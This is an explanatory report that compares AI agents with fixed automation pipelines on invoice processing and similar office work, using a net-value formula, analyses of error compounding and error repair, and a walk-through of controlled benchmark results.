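# When AI Agents Are Worth More Than Fixed Automation: Measuring the Gains, Costs and Risks of Autonomy

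## Fixed pipelines, agents and what is being compared

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to read and produce it, chooses the steps of a task while the task is under way. The model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action. The order of a task's steps and the rules that decide which comes next are called its control flow. An agent's model determines the control flow during the run, whereas in a fixed pipeline, the older way of automating office work, a programmer or analyst writes it before the first case arrives and software follows it.

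An agent can handle cases nobody foresaw. But it tends to cost more per case than a fixed pipeline, to behave differently from one run to the next, and to leave more openings for mistakes and attackers. Whether its freedom is worth these drawbacks depends a good deal on which agent and which pipeline one compares.

### One invoice, four designs

Suppose a supplier sends a company an invoice for $15,000. A person or program has to read it, find the matching contract, check that the terms agree and that the company has not already paid, and then pay, record the debt or ask a question. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey of AI systems that look things up before answering, works through a nearly identical case, in which a 2% discount for early payment reduces the amount to $14,700.

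Robotic process automation (RPA) handles the invoice with a script that operates ordinary software through its screens. The script opens the mailbox, copies whatever appears where the total normally is, pastes it into the accounting program and presses "save". A person wrote every rule, and the script uses no model. It will pay the full $15,000 unless its author accounted for discounts, and it may stop or copy the wrong figure when the layout changes. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), an experimental comparison of RPA and agents in healthcare, notes that scripts that work on websites also need frequent reconfiguration because page layouts change periodically.

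An LLM workflow still runs its steps in an order written in advance, but a model performs one or more of them. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a real workflow for invoices, built on n8n, an open-source platform for linking applications. A user uploads a file through Slack. The workflow checks whether the file is an image or a document, converts it to text, and passes the text to a Claude model, which extracts fields such as the vendor and the amount due. Ordinary code then fixes the format of the model's output, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database of earlier ones. A switch sends the invoice down one of several branches, and in ambiguous cases the workflow messages a person, who decides.

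The amount the model extracts helps determine which branch the workflow takes, but the model cannot add a branch. Tang and colleagues observe that the checks catch malformed, inconsistent or duplicate data but do not fully validate the fields against the original invoice, so a plausible misreading can go through.

A model can also write the steps itself, once, before anything runs. Given the invoice, it might list four: fetch this supplier's contract, compare the terms, compute the discounted amount, and prepare the payment. Software then executes the list unchanged. *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023) described an early system similar to this, which used GPT-4 to turn a plain-language request into a workflow written in program code. Two of the seven steps in its demonstration still called a model during the run, one to choose a branch and one to write an email. In the strict version,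 the plan cannot change in response to its results. If the contract is missing, the remaining steps make no sense and the plan fails. The same rigidity helps against attackers, because text hidden in an invoice cannot add a step.

The agent gets the invoice, a goal and a set of tools. It looks for the contract under the supplier's name and finds nothing. It then searches the email archive and finds a message from March saying that the supplier has changed its name, so it opens the contract under the old name and compares the terms. Nobody specified these steps in advance, and the agent may take different ones for the next invoice.

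| Design | Who decides the next step | When | Model calls per invoice | If the contract is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPA script | The script's author | Before any invoice arrives | None | It stops, or carries on with a wrong entry |
| LLM workflow | The workflow's author; a model's output may select a written branch | Before any invoice arrives | Set by the design | It takes the branch for unmatched cases, if there is one |
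| Plan written first, then followed | The model | After the invoice arrives, before the first step | One for the plan, plus any inside the steps | The plan fails and a person takes over |
| Agent | The model | After each result | Open, up to a limit | It looks elsewhere, asks a person or gives up |

The dividing lines follow *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey by Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) that sorts systems by whether their structure is settled before deployment, just before a run, or during it. Under the survey's rule for borderline cases, a pipeline with the instruction "if retrieval fails, retry once" is still fixed because its developer wrote the branch, while a system that adds a new check only after something goes wrong is not. By the same rule, a planner that revises its plan after each result counts as an agent.

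### How the agent loop works

A language model can only produce text, as Weber (2026) points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, a survey of 22 systems. To open a mailbox or move money, it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs on request. The model writes a short structured request, such as a search of the contract database for a given supplier. The software runs the search with its own credentials and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

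Repeating this gives the loop that researchers call reason-and-act, or ReAct. The model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, observes the result and reasons again, until it judges the task complete. Developers usually add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, so that an agent that cannot find a contract eventually stops searching.

The harness is the program that runs the loop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop, and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model receives. In this report, "harness" covers both, as well as any procedure the program imposes on the model. Two agents built on the same model can differ a great deal because of their harnesses.

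Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers commonly charge by the token. In a simple loop, the harness sends the whole history to the model at every round, so a ten-step run may put the same invoice through the model ten times. In the workflows in Weber's survey, the process fixes the number of model calls per task, whereas coding agents, which write and test software, have no fixed number.

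### From RPA to agents

RPA and related workflow platforms were widely used before language models could do much office work. They let trained staff assemble a process from ready-made blocks. Many RPA products can now run LLM workflows too, because vendors have added blocks that call a model to draft a customer reply, summarise a message or route it to the right desk.

As early as November 2023, Ye and colleagues argued that RPA took over only simple, mechanical labour, and proposed "agentic process automation" in its place. In their scheme, a model can work on the data flow, by writing a report or reading a document as one step among others, or on the control flow, by determining which step comes next. They rated plain RPA as efficient but unintelligent and LLM agents as intelligent but inefficient, which is a crude version of the present trade-off. Their evidence was a worked demonstration,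 which showed that the idea could run but not whether it was worth using.

In December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, drew a distinction between workflows and agents that many later writers use. *Building effective agents* defines workflows as systems that orchestrate models and tools "through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models direct their own process and use of tools. Schluntz and Zhang advised developers to start with the simplest solution that works, often a single well-prepared model call, and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome. They recommended workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps.

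The word "agent" has no settled meaning. The programmer Willison, in the commentary *Building effective agents*, praised Anthropic's text for defining the term clearly and complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone shares their meaning. Weber's definition covers any component that takes a prompt and returns a response. Tang and colleagues put "agentic workflows" in their title, yet in the 6,003 public n8n workflows they examined, the model's main job was text generation in 31% and planning or agentic execution in 17%. Readers of any study of "agents" therefore have to check who or what decided the next step.

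### Autonomy, permissions and approval

People often conflate three properties of agents that a designer can set separately. Autonomy is how much of the control flow the model decides, rather than a person or a script. Permissions are the data a system can read and the actions it can take. Approval is how often a person must agree to an action before the system takes it.

Part of the confusion comes from a long tradition of measuring automation by what is left for the human to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this tradition to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, continue it with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without user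 involvement. They treat it as the developer's choice, separate from capability, since a very capable agent may still have to ask before every action.

That definition suits their purpose of designing how people and agents work together, but it is less suited to comparing agents with pipelines. An RPA script that runs every night with nobody watching would score near the top of such a scale because it involves no user, even though no model decides anything in it. Under the narrower definition used here, that script has zero autonomy.

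Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that is permitted to call only a calculator. It has very little reach, yet it may run all day in the background without supervision. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank reach on a separate scale. The lowest level is a model that reasons only over the text it receives. Next come safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, and writes that are easy to undo, such as drafts. The highest level is actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments. Safin and Balta add that whether a payment can be undone depends on the payment, not on who authorised it.

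An accounts department could combine these settings in different ways. Its old RPA script might have permission to make payments without approval, but no autonomy. An agent that investigates mismatched invoices might choose every step but have read-only access, so the most harm it could do directly is to write a misleading memo. A third system might choose its own steps and have permission to make payments, with a clerk confirming each transfer. Even if the clerk can veto steps and is asked for approval often, this system is still an agent and not a pipeline, because the model proposes the steps.

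Human approval is not closely tied to autonomy. Tang and colleagues found an explicit human approval step before an outside action in only 2.78% of their workflows, most of which leave little to the model's choice. These are public templates, and companies may add approval steps when they adopt one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. With the same software, people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that from 14 August 2026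 a background classifier took over vetting each action by default in new sessions on several Claude Code plans.

Measuring the gains or losses from autonomy requires separating it from permissions and approval. If a company replaces a fixed pipeline with an agent, and at the same time widens access to the bank account and stops requiring a clerk's signature, a later wrong payment is weak evidence about the effect of autonomy. A fair test gives the agent and the pipeline the same permissions and approval rules. The one exception is access that only the agent needs. If it must search the email archive to be useful and the pipeline did not, the added exposure should count against the agent.

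### The baseline

The net gain from autonomy is the value of the agent minus the value of the best fixed pipeline for the same cases, with all costs and expected losses deducted from each. Companies seldom calculate it this way, because the figure they already have is the cost of having clerks do the work. Comparing an agent with unaided human work, or with doing nothing, can show that automation is worthwhile, but not that an agent was a better choice than a fixed pipeline.

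Suppose that, out of 100 invoices, an RPA script completes 60 correctly without help, a well-built LLM workflow completes 85 and an agent completes 92. The agent completes 92 more invoices than no automation would and 32 more than the script. But 25 of those 32 come from using a model that can read untidy documents, which the workflow also has. Letting the model choose the steps adds the other 7. Whether those 7 justify the extra expense and risk depends on what each outcome is worth in money. The comparison should also count the work of a clerk, who must handle the 15 invoices the workflow leaves or the 8 the agent leaves.

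A weak baseline therefore makes an agent look better than it is. The obvious case is comparing a new agent with a ten-year-old script, but subtler cases are common in research. Yue and colleagues warn that a system may look stronger because of a better structure, more computation or hidden retries. They cite OneFlow, a 2026 study that argues a strong single agent can reproduce some of the gains credited to teams of agents. Similarly, a fixed pipeline with the same model, documents and number of retries might match the single agent. Yue and colleagues find that a fixed design is often enough when the possible operations are few, a reliable check can tell good results from bad, and the work is repetitive; much invoice processing meets these conditions.

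The error can also run the other way, with autonomy blamed for faults in the harness. *Agent Harness for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of more than a hundred papers and reports, cites recent studies in which redesigning the harness, without changing the model, improved reliability by an order of magnitude. Gains that large probably mean the original harnesses were poor, but a hurried comparison would use a poor harness too. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, kept making mistakes with relative file paths after leaving its starting folder. The developers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. In a test run before the change, those failures would have counted against autonomy, although the tool's design caused them.

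The sensible comparison is with the best pipeline that the organisation could build and maintain with about the effort it would put into the agent. An analyst with unlimited time could write a branch for nearly every odd invoice, but no company has that time. This standard can favour the agent where cases are so varied that writing the branches would cost more than the task is worth.

The design in which a model plans first helps show where a gain comes from. If this planner beats the LLM workflow with the same model and tools, fitting the steps to each invoice has value. If the agent beats the planner, the further gain comes from reacting to results. If the model's plans are nearly the same for every invoice, the company can check one and run it as a fixed pipeline from then on.

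## A formula for the net gain from autonomy

The number of completed invoices doesn't reflect the cost of mistakes. If the software leaves an invoice unprocessed, a clerk can handle it for a few dollars, but a payment to the wrong supplier may cost far more. Comparing an agent with a pipeline therefore requires a dollar value for each possible outcome.

### The terms

Suppose a system receives N cases a month. It handles a share c of them, called its coverage, and people handle the rest. The system gets a share q of its cases right, and each of these is worth v to the organisation. Each wrong one has no value and causes a loss L, such as the cost of recovering a mistaken payment. Every case the system handles also costs k to run and r to review. The review cost is an average, so if a check costs $5 and a clerk checks one case in ten, r is $0.50.

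An attack succeeds on any one case with probability a and does damage D, which makes the expected loss from attacks aD per case. A case that goes to a person costs h and still yields v. Finally, U is monthly upkeep, mostly the time of the staff who repair scripts, revise instructions and test changes. Together:

Monthly value = N × [c(qv − (1 − q)L − k − r − aD) + (1 − c)(v − h)] − U

The net gain from autonomy is the agent's monthly value minus the pipeline's. An organisation can estimate most of the terms from its own records and a trial run.

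*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses a similar formula to choose between language models. It adds to each model's running cost a price for every error, every second of delay and every query the model declines. Each price is what the user would pay to avoid the event. In the formula above, the price of an error is v + L, because a wrong case forfeits v as well as causing L, and the price of declining is h. The formula has no separate term for delay, but where waiting matters, an organisation can add a dollar amount per minute to k.

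Zellinger and Thomson also show how to estimate the price of an error in dollars, using medical diagnosis as an example. They assume that there is one malpractice suit per 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of suits involve a genuine error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. So about one error in 1,500 leads to a suit, and if each suit costs $500,000, the price of an error is about $333. This covers only malpractice payouts, so a hospital that also counted the harm to patients would set a higher price.

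*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) proposes a similar sum for a single workflow: labour saved, errors avoided and revenue added, minus the costs of computing, tools and oversight and the expected loss from wrong changes to records. It hypothesises that oversight and expected loss often dominate in financial services.

### A worked example

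The figures below are invented. An office receives 10,000 cases a month. A correct case is worth $12, an error costs $40, and handling a case by hand costs $8.

| | Pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (c) | 70% | 95% |
| Share correct (q) | 99% | 96% |
| Run cost (k) | $0.03 | $0.19 |
| Review cost (r) | $0 | $0.50 |
| Expected attack loss (aD) | $0 | $0.50 (1 in 100,000 × $50,000) |
| Monthly upkeep (U) | $3,000 | $1,000 |
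| Value per handled case | $11.45 | $8.73 |
| Monthly value | $89,150 | $83,935 |

The pipeline has the higher upkeep because its scripts need frequent repair. Its 7,000 cases bring in $80,150. People handle the other 3,000 at a margin of $4 each, which adds $12,000, and upkeep costs $3,000. The agent's 9,500 cases bring in $82,935, the remaining 500 add $2,000, and upkeep costs $1,000. The net gain from autonomy is therefore minus $5,215 a month, even though the agent handles 2,500 more cases.

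On the 2,500 cases that only the agent can take over from people, it earns $11,825 more than they would, and it saves $2,000 in upkeep. But on the 7,000 cases the pipeline was already handling, it loses $19,040 compared with the pipeline, or $2.72 a case. Of that $2.72, $1.56 comes from being three percentage points less accurate, $0.50 from review, $0.50 from attacks and only $0.16 from the higher run cost, even though the agent costs six times as much to run.

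Zellinger and Thomson reached a similar conclusion with real models on difficult mathematics problems. When they assigned no cost to waiting time, models that reason at length before answering were worth their extra cost if a mistake cost more than one cent. When they priced waiting time at $10 a minute, a mistake had to cost more than $10.

### Giving the agent only the leftovers

The office could also keep the pipeline for its 7,000 cases, send 2,500 of the remaining 3,000 to the agent and leave 500, or 5% of all cases, to people. If the agent is still 96% correct on the cases it receives, this arrangement yields $99,975 after upkeep on both systems. That is $10,825 more than the pipeline alone and $16,040 more than the agent alone.

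The agent can be less accurate than the pipeline and still be useful here, because the alternative is a person who costs $8 per case. A leftover case is worth $52q − $41.19 with the agent and $4 with a person, so the agent is worth more if it gets more than about 87% of cases right. Including its $1,000 of upkeep, spread over the 2,500 cases, raises this threshold to about 88%.

On routine cases, however, even an agent that never made a mistake would earn $10.81 per case, against the pipeline's $11.45, because the office would still pay for review and bear the risk of attack. Over 7,000 cases the difference is $4,480, more than the $3,000 of upkeep the office would save by retiring the pipeline. With these figures, the agent is worth using only on the leftover cases. A more accurate model would not change that, but cheaper review or less exposure to attack might.

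This assumes that the pipeline can identify the cases it cannot handle. Zellinger and Thomson tested a comparable arrangement, a cascade, in which a small model answers what it can and passes the rest to a large one. Using the large model for everything typically did better once an error cost as little as $0.10. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which did better than the large model at error costs up to $10,000, although Llama 3.1 405B did comparatively poorly alone. The results depended on how well the first model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes. A script that rejects every invoice without a contract number clearly flags the cases it cannot handle, but an LLM workflow can misread the total and carry on without flagging anything. If the pipeline in the example were only 94% correct on the cases it kept, it would lose nearly all its advantage per case.

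### Error compounding

For a task with several steps, a common way to estimate q is to multiply the success rates of the steps. If a single failure ruins the case, five steps that each succeed 95% of the time give 0.95⁵, or 77%, and ten steps give 60%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless run drops to half. That length is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the success rate per step, which gives between 13 and 14 steps at 95% and 69 steps at 99%. To be 96% correct over ten steps, as in the worked example, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.6% per step.

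The rule also applies to LLM workflows, since each of their successive model calls can fail. Agents are more exposed to it because their number of steps isn't fixed and they can also choose the wrong next step.

*Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots for static analysis (examining program code without running it), found that an agent returned the right result in 25.0% of tasks, against 58.3% for another design using the same model. The agent averaged 4.8 steps, and the researchers estimated that with 90% accuracy per step, errors would compound to leave it right in roughly 59% of tasks. Compounding at that rate would therefore explain only part of the failure, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not isolate the cause.

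Multiplying the steps' success rates is valid only when steps fail independently, and steps in the same case often do not. A badly scanned invoice, for example, may spoil all five. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that hold without independence. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time, all five succeed together between 75% and 95% of the time. Multiplication gives 77%, close to the bottom of that range. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the example of two steps that both succeed when the same coin lands heads. The pair succeeds half the time, but multiplication predicts a quarter. They also tested two models in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands. Beyond the first few steps, multiplication understated how many runs were still free of errors.

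Correlated errors do more harm when a second model is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes. Bhardwaj and Singh (2026) found in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that two copies of one model both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. If each copy failed on 10% of cases, both would fail on 1% if their errors were independent, but on about 9.5% at the measured overlap, so the second copy would add very little protection.

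Step accuracy also changes during a run. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, gave them the plan and all the numbers, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models made more errors when their history contained more of them, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) had a small open model do the same 24 steps of arithmetic in tasks of two lengths. It got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended at step 24, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Both studies used artificial tasks, but they suggest that accuracy measured on short tasks may overstate accuracy on long ones.

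Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that failure becomes less likely as a task proceeds. Zhao shows that the data cannot establish this either, because if some tasks are harder than others, a constant failure rate within each can produce the same overall curve. The uncertainty is largest at the high reliability that office work often needs. Two curves that fit the data about equally well differ twentyfold on how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time.

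### When agents repair their errors

The compounding rule also assumes that every error is final. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 agent runs on web and desktop tasks and found that the agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors without help, usually within two or three steps. If an agent repaired that share of its errors in the five-step example, its success rate would rise from 77% to about 88%. On the desktop tasks, the share of errors repaired ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Harder tasks probably explain some of that gap, since they would produce both more errors that agents can't repair and more failures.

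Agents are better at noticing explicit errors, such as a timeout, than plausible wrong values, such as an incorrect exchange rate. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models by planting faults in their tools. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to be right.

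*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found a similar division in work across several desktop applications. Agents immediately corrected slips in carrying out an action, but they often failed to detect that they had misread a screen and struggled to locate the source of a planning error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record already contained evidence against the error, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents catch errors in general.

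Even a corrected error can leave damage behind. *SecondChance* (2026) distinguishes correcting an error from recovering completely, and no model recovered completely in more than 21% of unaided runs in any test environment. In one environment, 40 of 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place. A q that counts only completed tasks would not reflect these uncorrected errors.

Software can also do the checking. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors along the way. Without correction, a system that is 99.99% accurate per step would have almost no chance of getting a million steps right. But the method only works on tasks that can be divided this way, and those tasks often suit a fixed pipeline too.

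### Yang and Zhu's model of workflows

The formula treats q and k as separate numbers, although spending more on a run can make it more reliable. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) models this connection. Each model-based step uses X tokens for reasoning and L for output (here L is a length, not a loss). The step takes a fixed delay plus each number of tokens divided by its processing speed. Its reliability is (1 − e^(−αX))(1 − e^(−βL)), where α and β measure how quickly extra reasoning and output tokens improve the result. Each extra token of either kind improves reliability less than the one before.

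For steps in sequence, the model adds the times and multiplies the reliabilities. For two steps in parallel, the slower one determines the time. If both must succeed, the model again multiplies their reliabilities. If only one must succeed, the chance of success is one minus the chance that both fail.

Yang and Zhu also ask how to divide a fixed budget of output tokens among steps in sequence. The best division gives every step the same gain in the logarithm of reliability from its last token. They call this common gain, θ, the shadow price of a token, and the best number of tokens for a step is (1/β)ln(1 + β/θ). Their numerical example has five steps and 12,000 tokens. Assuming perfect reasoning, we calculate that the step that improves most slowly gets about 4,200 tokens and the one that improves fastest gets about 1,260. The sequence then succeeds about 74% of the time, compared with 61%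 if every step gets 2,400 tokens.

This models a pipeline more than an agent, since a designer can divide the budget in advance only if the steps are known. It also assumes that failures are independent, and its only test is the numerical example. For this report's purposes, the weakest part is the feedback loop, in which two steps repeat K times. Yang and Zhu require both steps to succeed in every round, so if each has a 95% chance of success, their joint chance falls from 90% for one round to 74% for three. In a real feedback loop, later rounds are meant to fix earlier mistakes, and Duan and colleagues' results suggest that they often do. The model also charges users only for output tokens, which would understate the bill for an agent that rereads its whole history at every step.

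### Coverage, review and accuracy move together

A system that handles only high-confidence cases will have low coverage and high accuracy. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes this for financial documents, where software accepts a document if its confidence is above a threshold and a person reviews the rest. Lowering the threshold raises c and usually lowers q. An organisation should therefore compare systems with each set to its own best threshold.

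Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching 76% accuracy required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

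How much to review depends on the later effects of an unreviewed mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors that spread through later unreviewed actions, so harm grows faster than the number of unreviewed actions. When the expected harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy in the model leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. When the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, the best policy leaves 8% unreviewed. Using a fixed r can hide the choice of how much to review.

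### Accuracy on different cases

The 99% and 96% in the worked example are measured on different sets of cases. The pipeline's figure covers the 7,000 cases it accepts, which are probably the easy ones, while the agent's covers those and 2,500 harder ones. Suppose the agent is also 99% correct on the easy cases. To average 96%, it must then get only 87.6% of the harder cases right, and the $10,825 gain from giving it those cases becomes a loss of $95. If it is 98% correct on the easy cases, it must get 90.4% of the harder ones right, and the gain is $3,545. The office therefore can't tell from the agent's overall accuracy whether it is worth using. It needs to test both systems on the easy cases and measure the agent separately on the harder ones.

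The formula also assumes that people make no mistakes, which favours the system that hands more work to them. If people got 4% of their cases wrong, with the same $40 loss per mistake, the agent alone and the pipeline alone would come out almost equal.

### Rare, large losses

The expected loss of $0.50 a case is an average of rare, large losses. With 9,500 cases a month and the example's odds, the office has about a 9% chance of at least one successful attack in any month. The agent is worth $88,685 in a month without an attack, nearly as much as the pipeline, and $38,685 in a month with one. A short trial will probably include no successful attacks, which would make the agent look better than it is.

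The average would be the same if an attack succeeded once in ten million cases and cost $5 million. At this volume, that is about one successful attack every 88 years, but it could bankrupt a small firm. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes the benefits of automation as gradual and its failures as abrupt and hard to reverse, which leads evaluators to look at the worst case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that insurers must hold much more capital when losses are more variable, even if the expected loss is the same.

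A risk-averse organisation can account for this by multiplying aD by a factor above one, or by limiting losses in the worst months. Chatrath and colleagues allow such a limit alongside their reliability target. One version caps conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in, for example, the worst 1% of outcomes. The limit can rule out an agent whose average value is higher.

Choosing a and D is still largely guesswork. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for agents, draws on records of cyberattacks, software failures and AI incidents. It treats none of these as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims, so it tests a range of scenarios. In the worked example, if the agent is 96% correct on the leftovers, the expected attack loss on them could be nearly ten times as high before the office would do better using only the pipeline and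 people.

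## Controlled tests on business and reasoning tasks

The worked example used made-up accuracy figures and running costs. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, measured both on 19 tasks. They gave a hand-built workflow and an agent the same model and tools. The tasks come from public test sets and include questions about financial reports, tax and baggage-fee rules, medical calculations, scheduling, logic puzzles and retail customer service.

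Some of the tools were ordinary Python functions, such as calculators and database queries. Others were "pseudo-tools", which each sent one part of the case to a separate model call. In the workflow, a researcher-written program called the tools in a set order, while in the agent, the model chose which tools to call in a reason-and-act loop. Every model call used DeepSeek-V3.1, and the scores come from cases the researchers had set aside during development.

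The workflows answered an average of 64% of cases correctly at a cost of $0.70 per 100 cases, and the agent answered 56% correctly at $1.66. Each correct answer therefore cost about 1.1 cents with the workflows and 3.0 cents with the agent. If each error costs $52 in lost value and damage, as in the worked example, the workflows' higher accuracy saves about $4 a case, while their lower running cost saves about one cent.

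| Task | Test cases | Workflow correct | Agent correct | Workflow cost per 100 | Agent cost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports (FinQA) | 300 | 0.75 | 0.32 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Income tax rules | 100 | 0.50 | 0.15 | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| Tracking moved objects | 106 | 0.58 | 0.36 | $0.34 | $0.99 |
| Medical records | 300 | 0.87 | 0.69 | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Calendar scheduling | 100 | 0.62 | 0.46 | $0.46 | $0.79 |
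| Meeting planning | 100 | 0.37 | 0.23 | $0.57 | $0.91 |
| Team allocation | 100 | 0.61 | 0.49 | $0.28 | $1.38 |
| Airline baggage fees | 100 | 0.98 | 0.89 | $0.97 | $2.40 |
| Murder mysteries | 100 | 0.68 | 0.62 | $0.47 | $1.34 |
| Trip planning | 100 | 0.21 | 0.16 | $0.37 | $1.19 |
| Medical scores from written rules | 380 | 0.50 | 0.47 | $0.27 | $1.29 |
| Basketball contract rules | 46 | 0.61 | 0.59 | $1.49 | $2.95 |
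| Plausible sports sentences | 75 | 0.87 | 0.88 | $0.13 | $0.29 |
| Medical scores from formulas | 660 | 0.81 | 0.82 | $0.15 | $1.20 |
| Retail customer service | 54 | 0.52 | 0.56 | $4.75 | $7.03 |
| Geometric shapes | 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 | $0.63 | $2.40 |
| Arithmetic from tables | 100 | 0.90 | 0.97 | $0.07 | $0.69 |
| Date reasoning | 100 | 0.84 | 0.93 | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 60 | 0.63 | 0.72 | $0.21 | $0.54 |

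### Where each design won

The workflow won 12 tasks, by an average of 15 points, and the agent won 7, by an average of 5. Seven of the 19 gaps are five points or less and could easily be due to chance, given the size of the test sets. On basketball contracts, for example, the workflow led by one case out of 46. The workflow's average lead across all 19 tasks is eight points, but it falls to four without financial reports and income tax.

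On those two tasks, much the same procedure fits every case. A program finds the relevant figures and passes them to code that does the arithmetic. The agent had the same code but had to decide when to call it and what to pass it. The agent seems to have had more trouble with the tools than with the questions, because a single model call with no tools scored 0.62 on the financial reports, nearly twice the agent's score. On income tax, a single call with a carefully tuned prompt scored 0.55, compared with 0.15 for the agent.

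Five of the agent's seven wins are on short puzzles or sums, where the workflows may have done worse because they split up problems the model could handle whole. A single call with a tuned prompt beat both the agent and the workflows on the penguin questions (0.98), the shape questions (0.63) and medical formulas (0.86). These results are weak evidence for agents, since the best system used neither a loop nor a sequence of steps.

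Retail customer service is closer to the kind of task agents are usually recommended for. A customer's reply can change the next step, and the system must look up and alter orders, so a single model call scored only 0.11. But the agent beat the workflow by just two cases out of 54. The workflow was also fairly flexible, because it used a model call to choose among several written procedures.

An organisation that picked the better of the two designs for each task would average 0.66, only two points more than one that used workflows for every task, so autonomy could add little with this model and these tools.

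Kumar and colleagues also tested a planner, which wrote its plan as a program. It averaged 0.49 at $0.90 per 100 cases. Letting the model fit the steps to each case therefore lowered the average by 15 points compared with the workflow, and letting it also react to results raised it by 7. The planner's scores varied widely by task, from 0.67 at tracking moved objects, where it beat both other designs, to 0.02 on basketball contracts.

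### How fair the test was to the agent

The researchers, most of them current or future master's students, spent about six weeks building and tuning the systems, with each person taking one to three tasks. The agent in the main comparison ran on a default prompt generated from the task description. It had the tools the researchers developed but not the procedure for using them. The eight-point gap therefore combines the benefit of knowing a good procedure with the benefit of enforcing it, and only the second is lost by making the agent autonomous.

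Better instructions might have closed much of the gap between the agent and the workflows. For single model calls, tuning the prompt raised the average from 0.47 to 0.56. Kumar and colleagues attribute much of that gain to prompts that suggested steps to follow; without such prompts, the average was 0.50. An agent might gain less, but the full 0.09 increase is larger than the gap.

The tools may also have suited the workflows better than the agent. In another experiment, a model derived new pseudo-tools from records of earlier runs. With these, the agent's average score on eight tasks rose from 0.44 to 0.54, close to the hand-built workflows' 0.55. Model-written workflows beat both. The new tools also raised the agent's cost from $1.15 to $11.17 per 100 cases, mostly because of the basketball task.

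Some of the agent's failures came from software faults. Its tool calls often failed because of errors in syntax or content. In a separate set of runs, the harness treated DeepSeek's tool calls as ordinary text and never executed them, so every affected agent scored zero. The same fault can't have blocked the agent throughout the main comparison, because it scored too well there. The scores are still uncertain, since Kumar and colleagues report 0.62 for the agent on murder mysteries in their main results but 0.48 where they repeat that result as a baseline.

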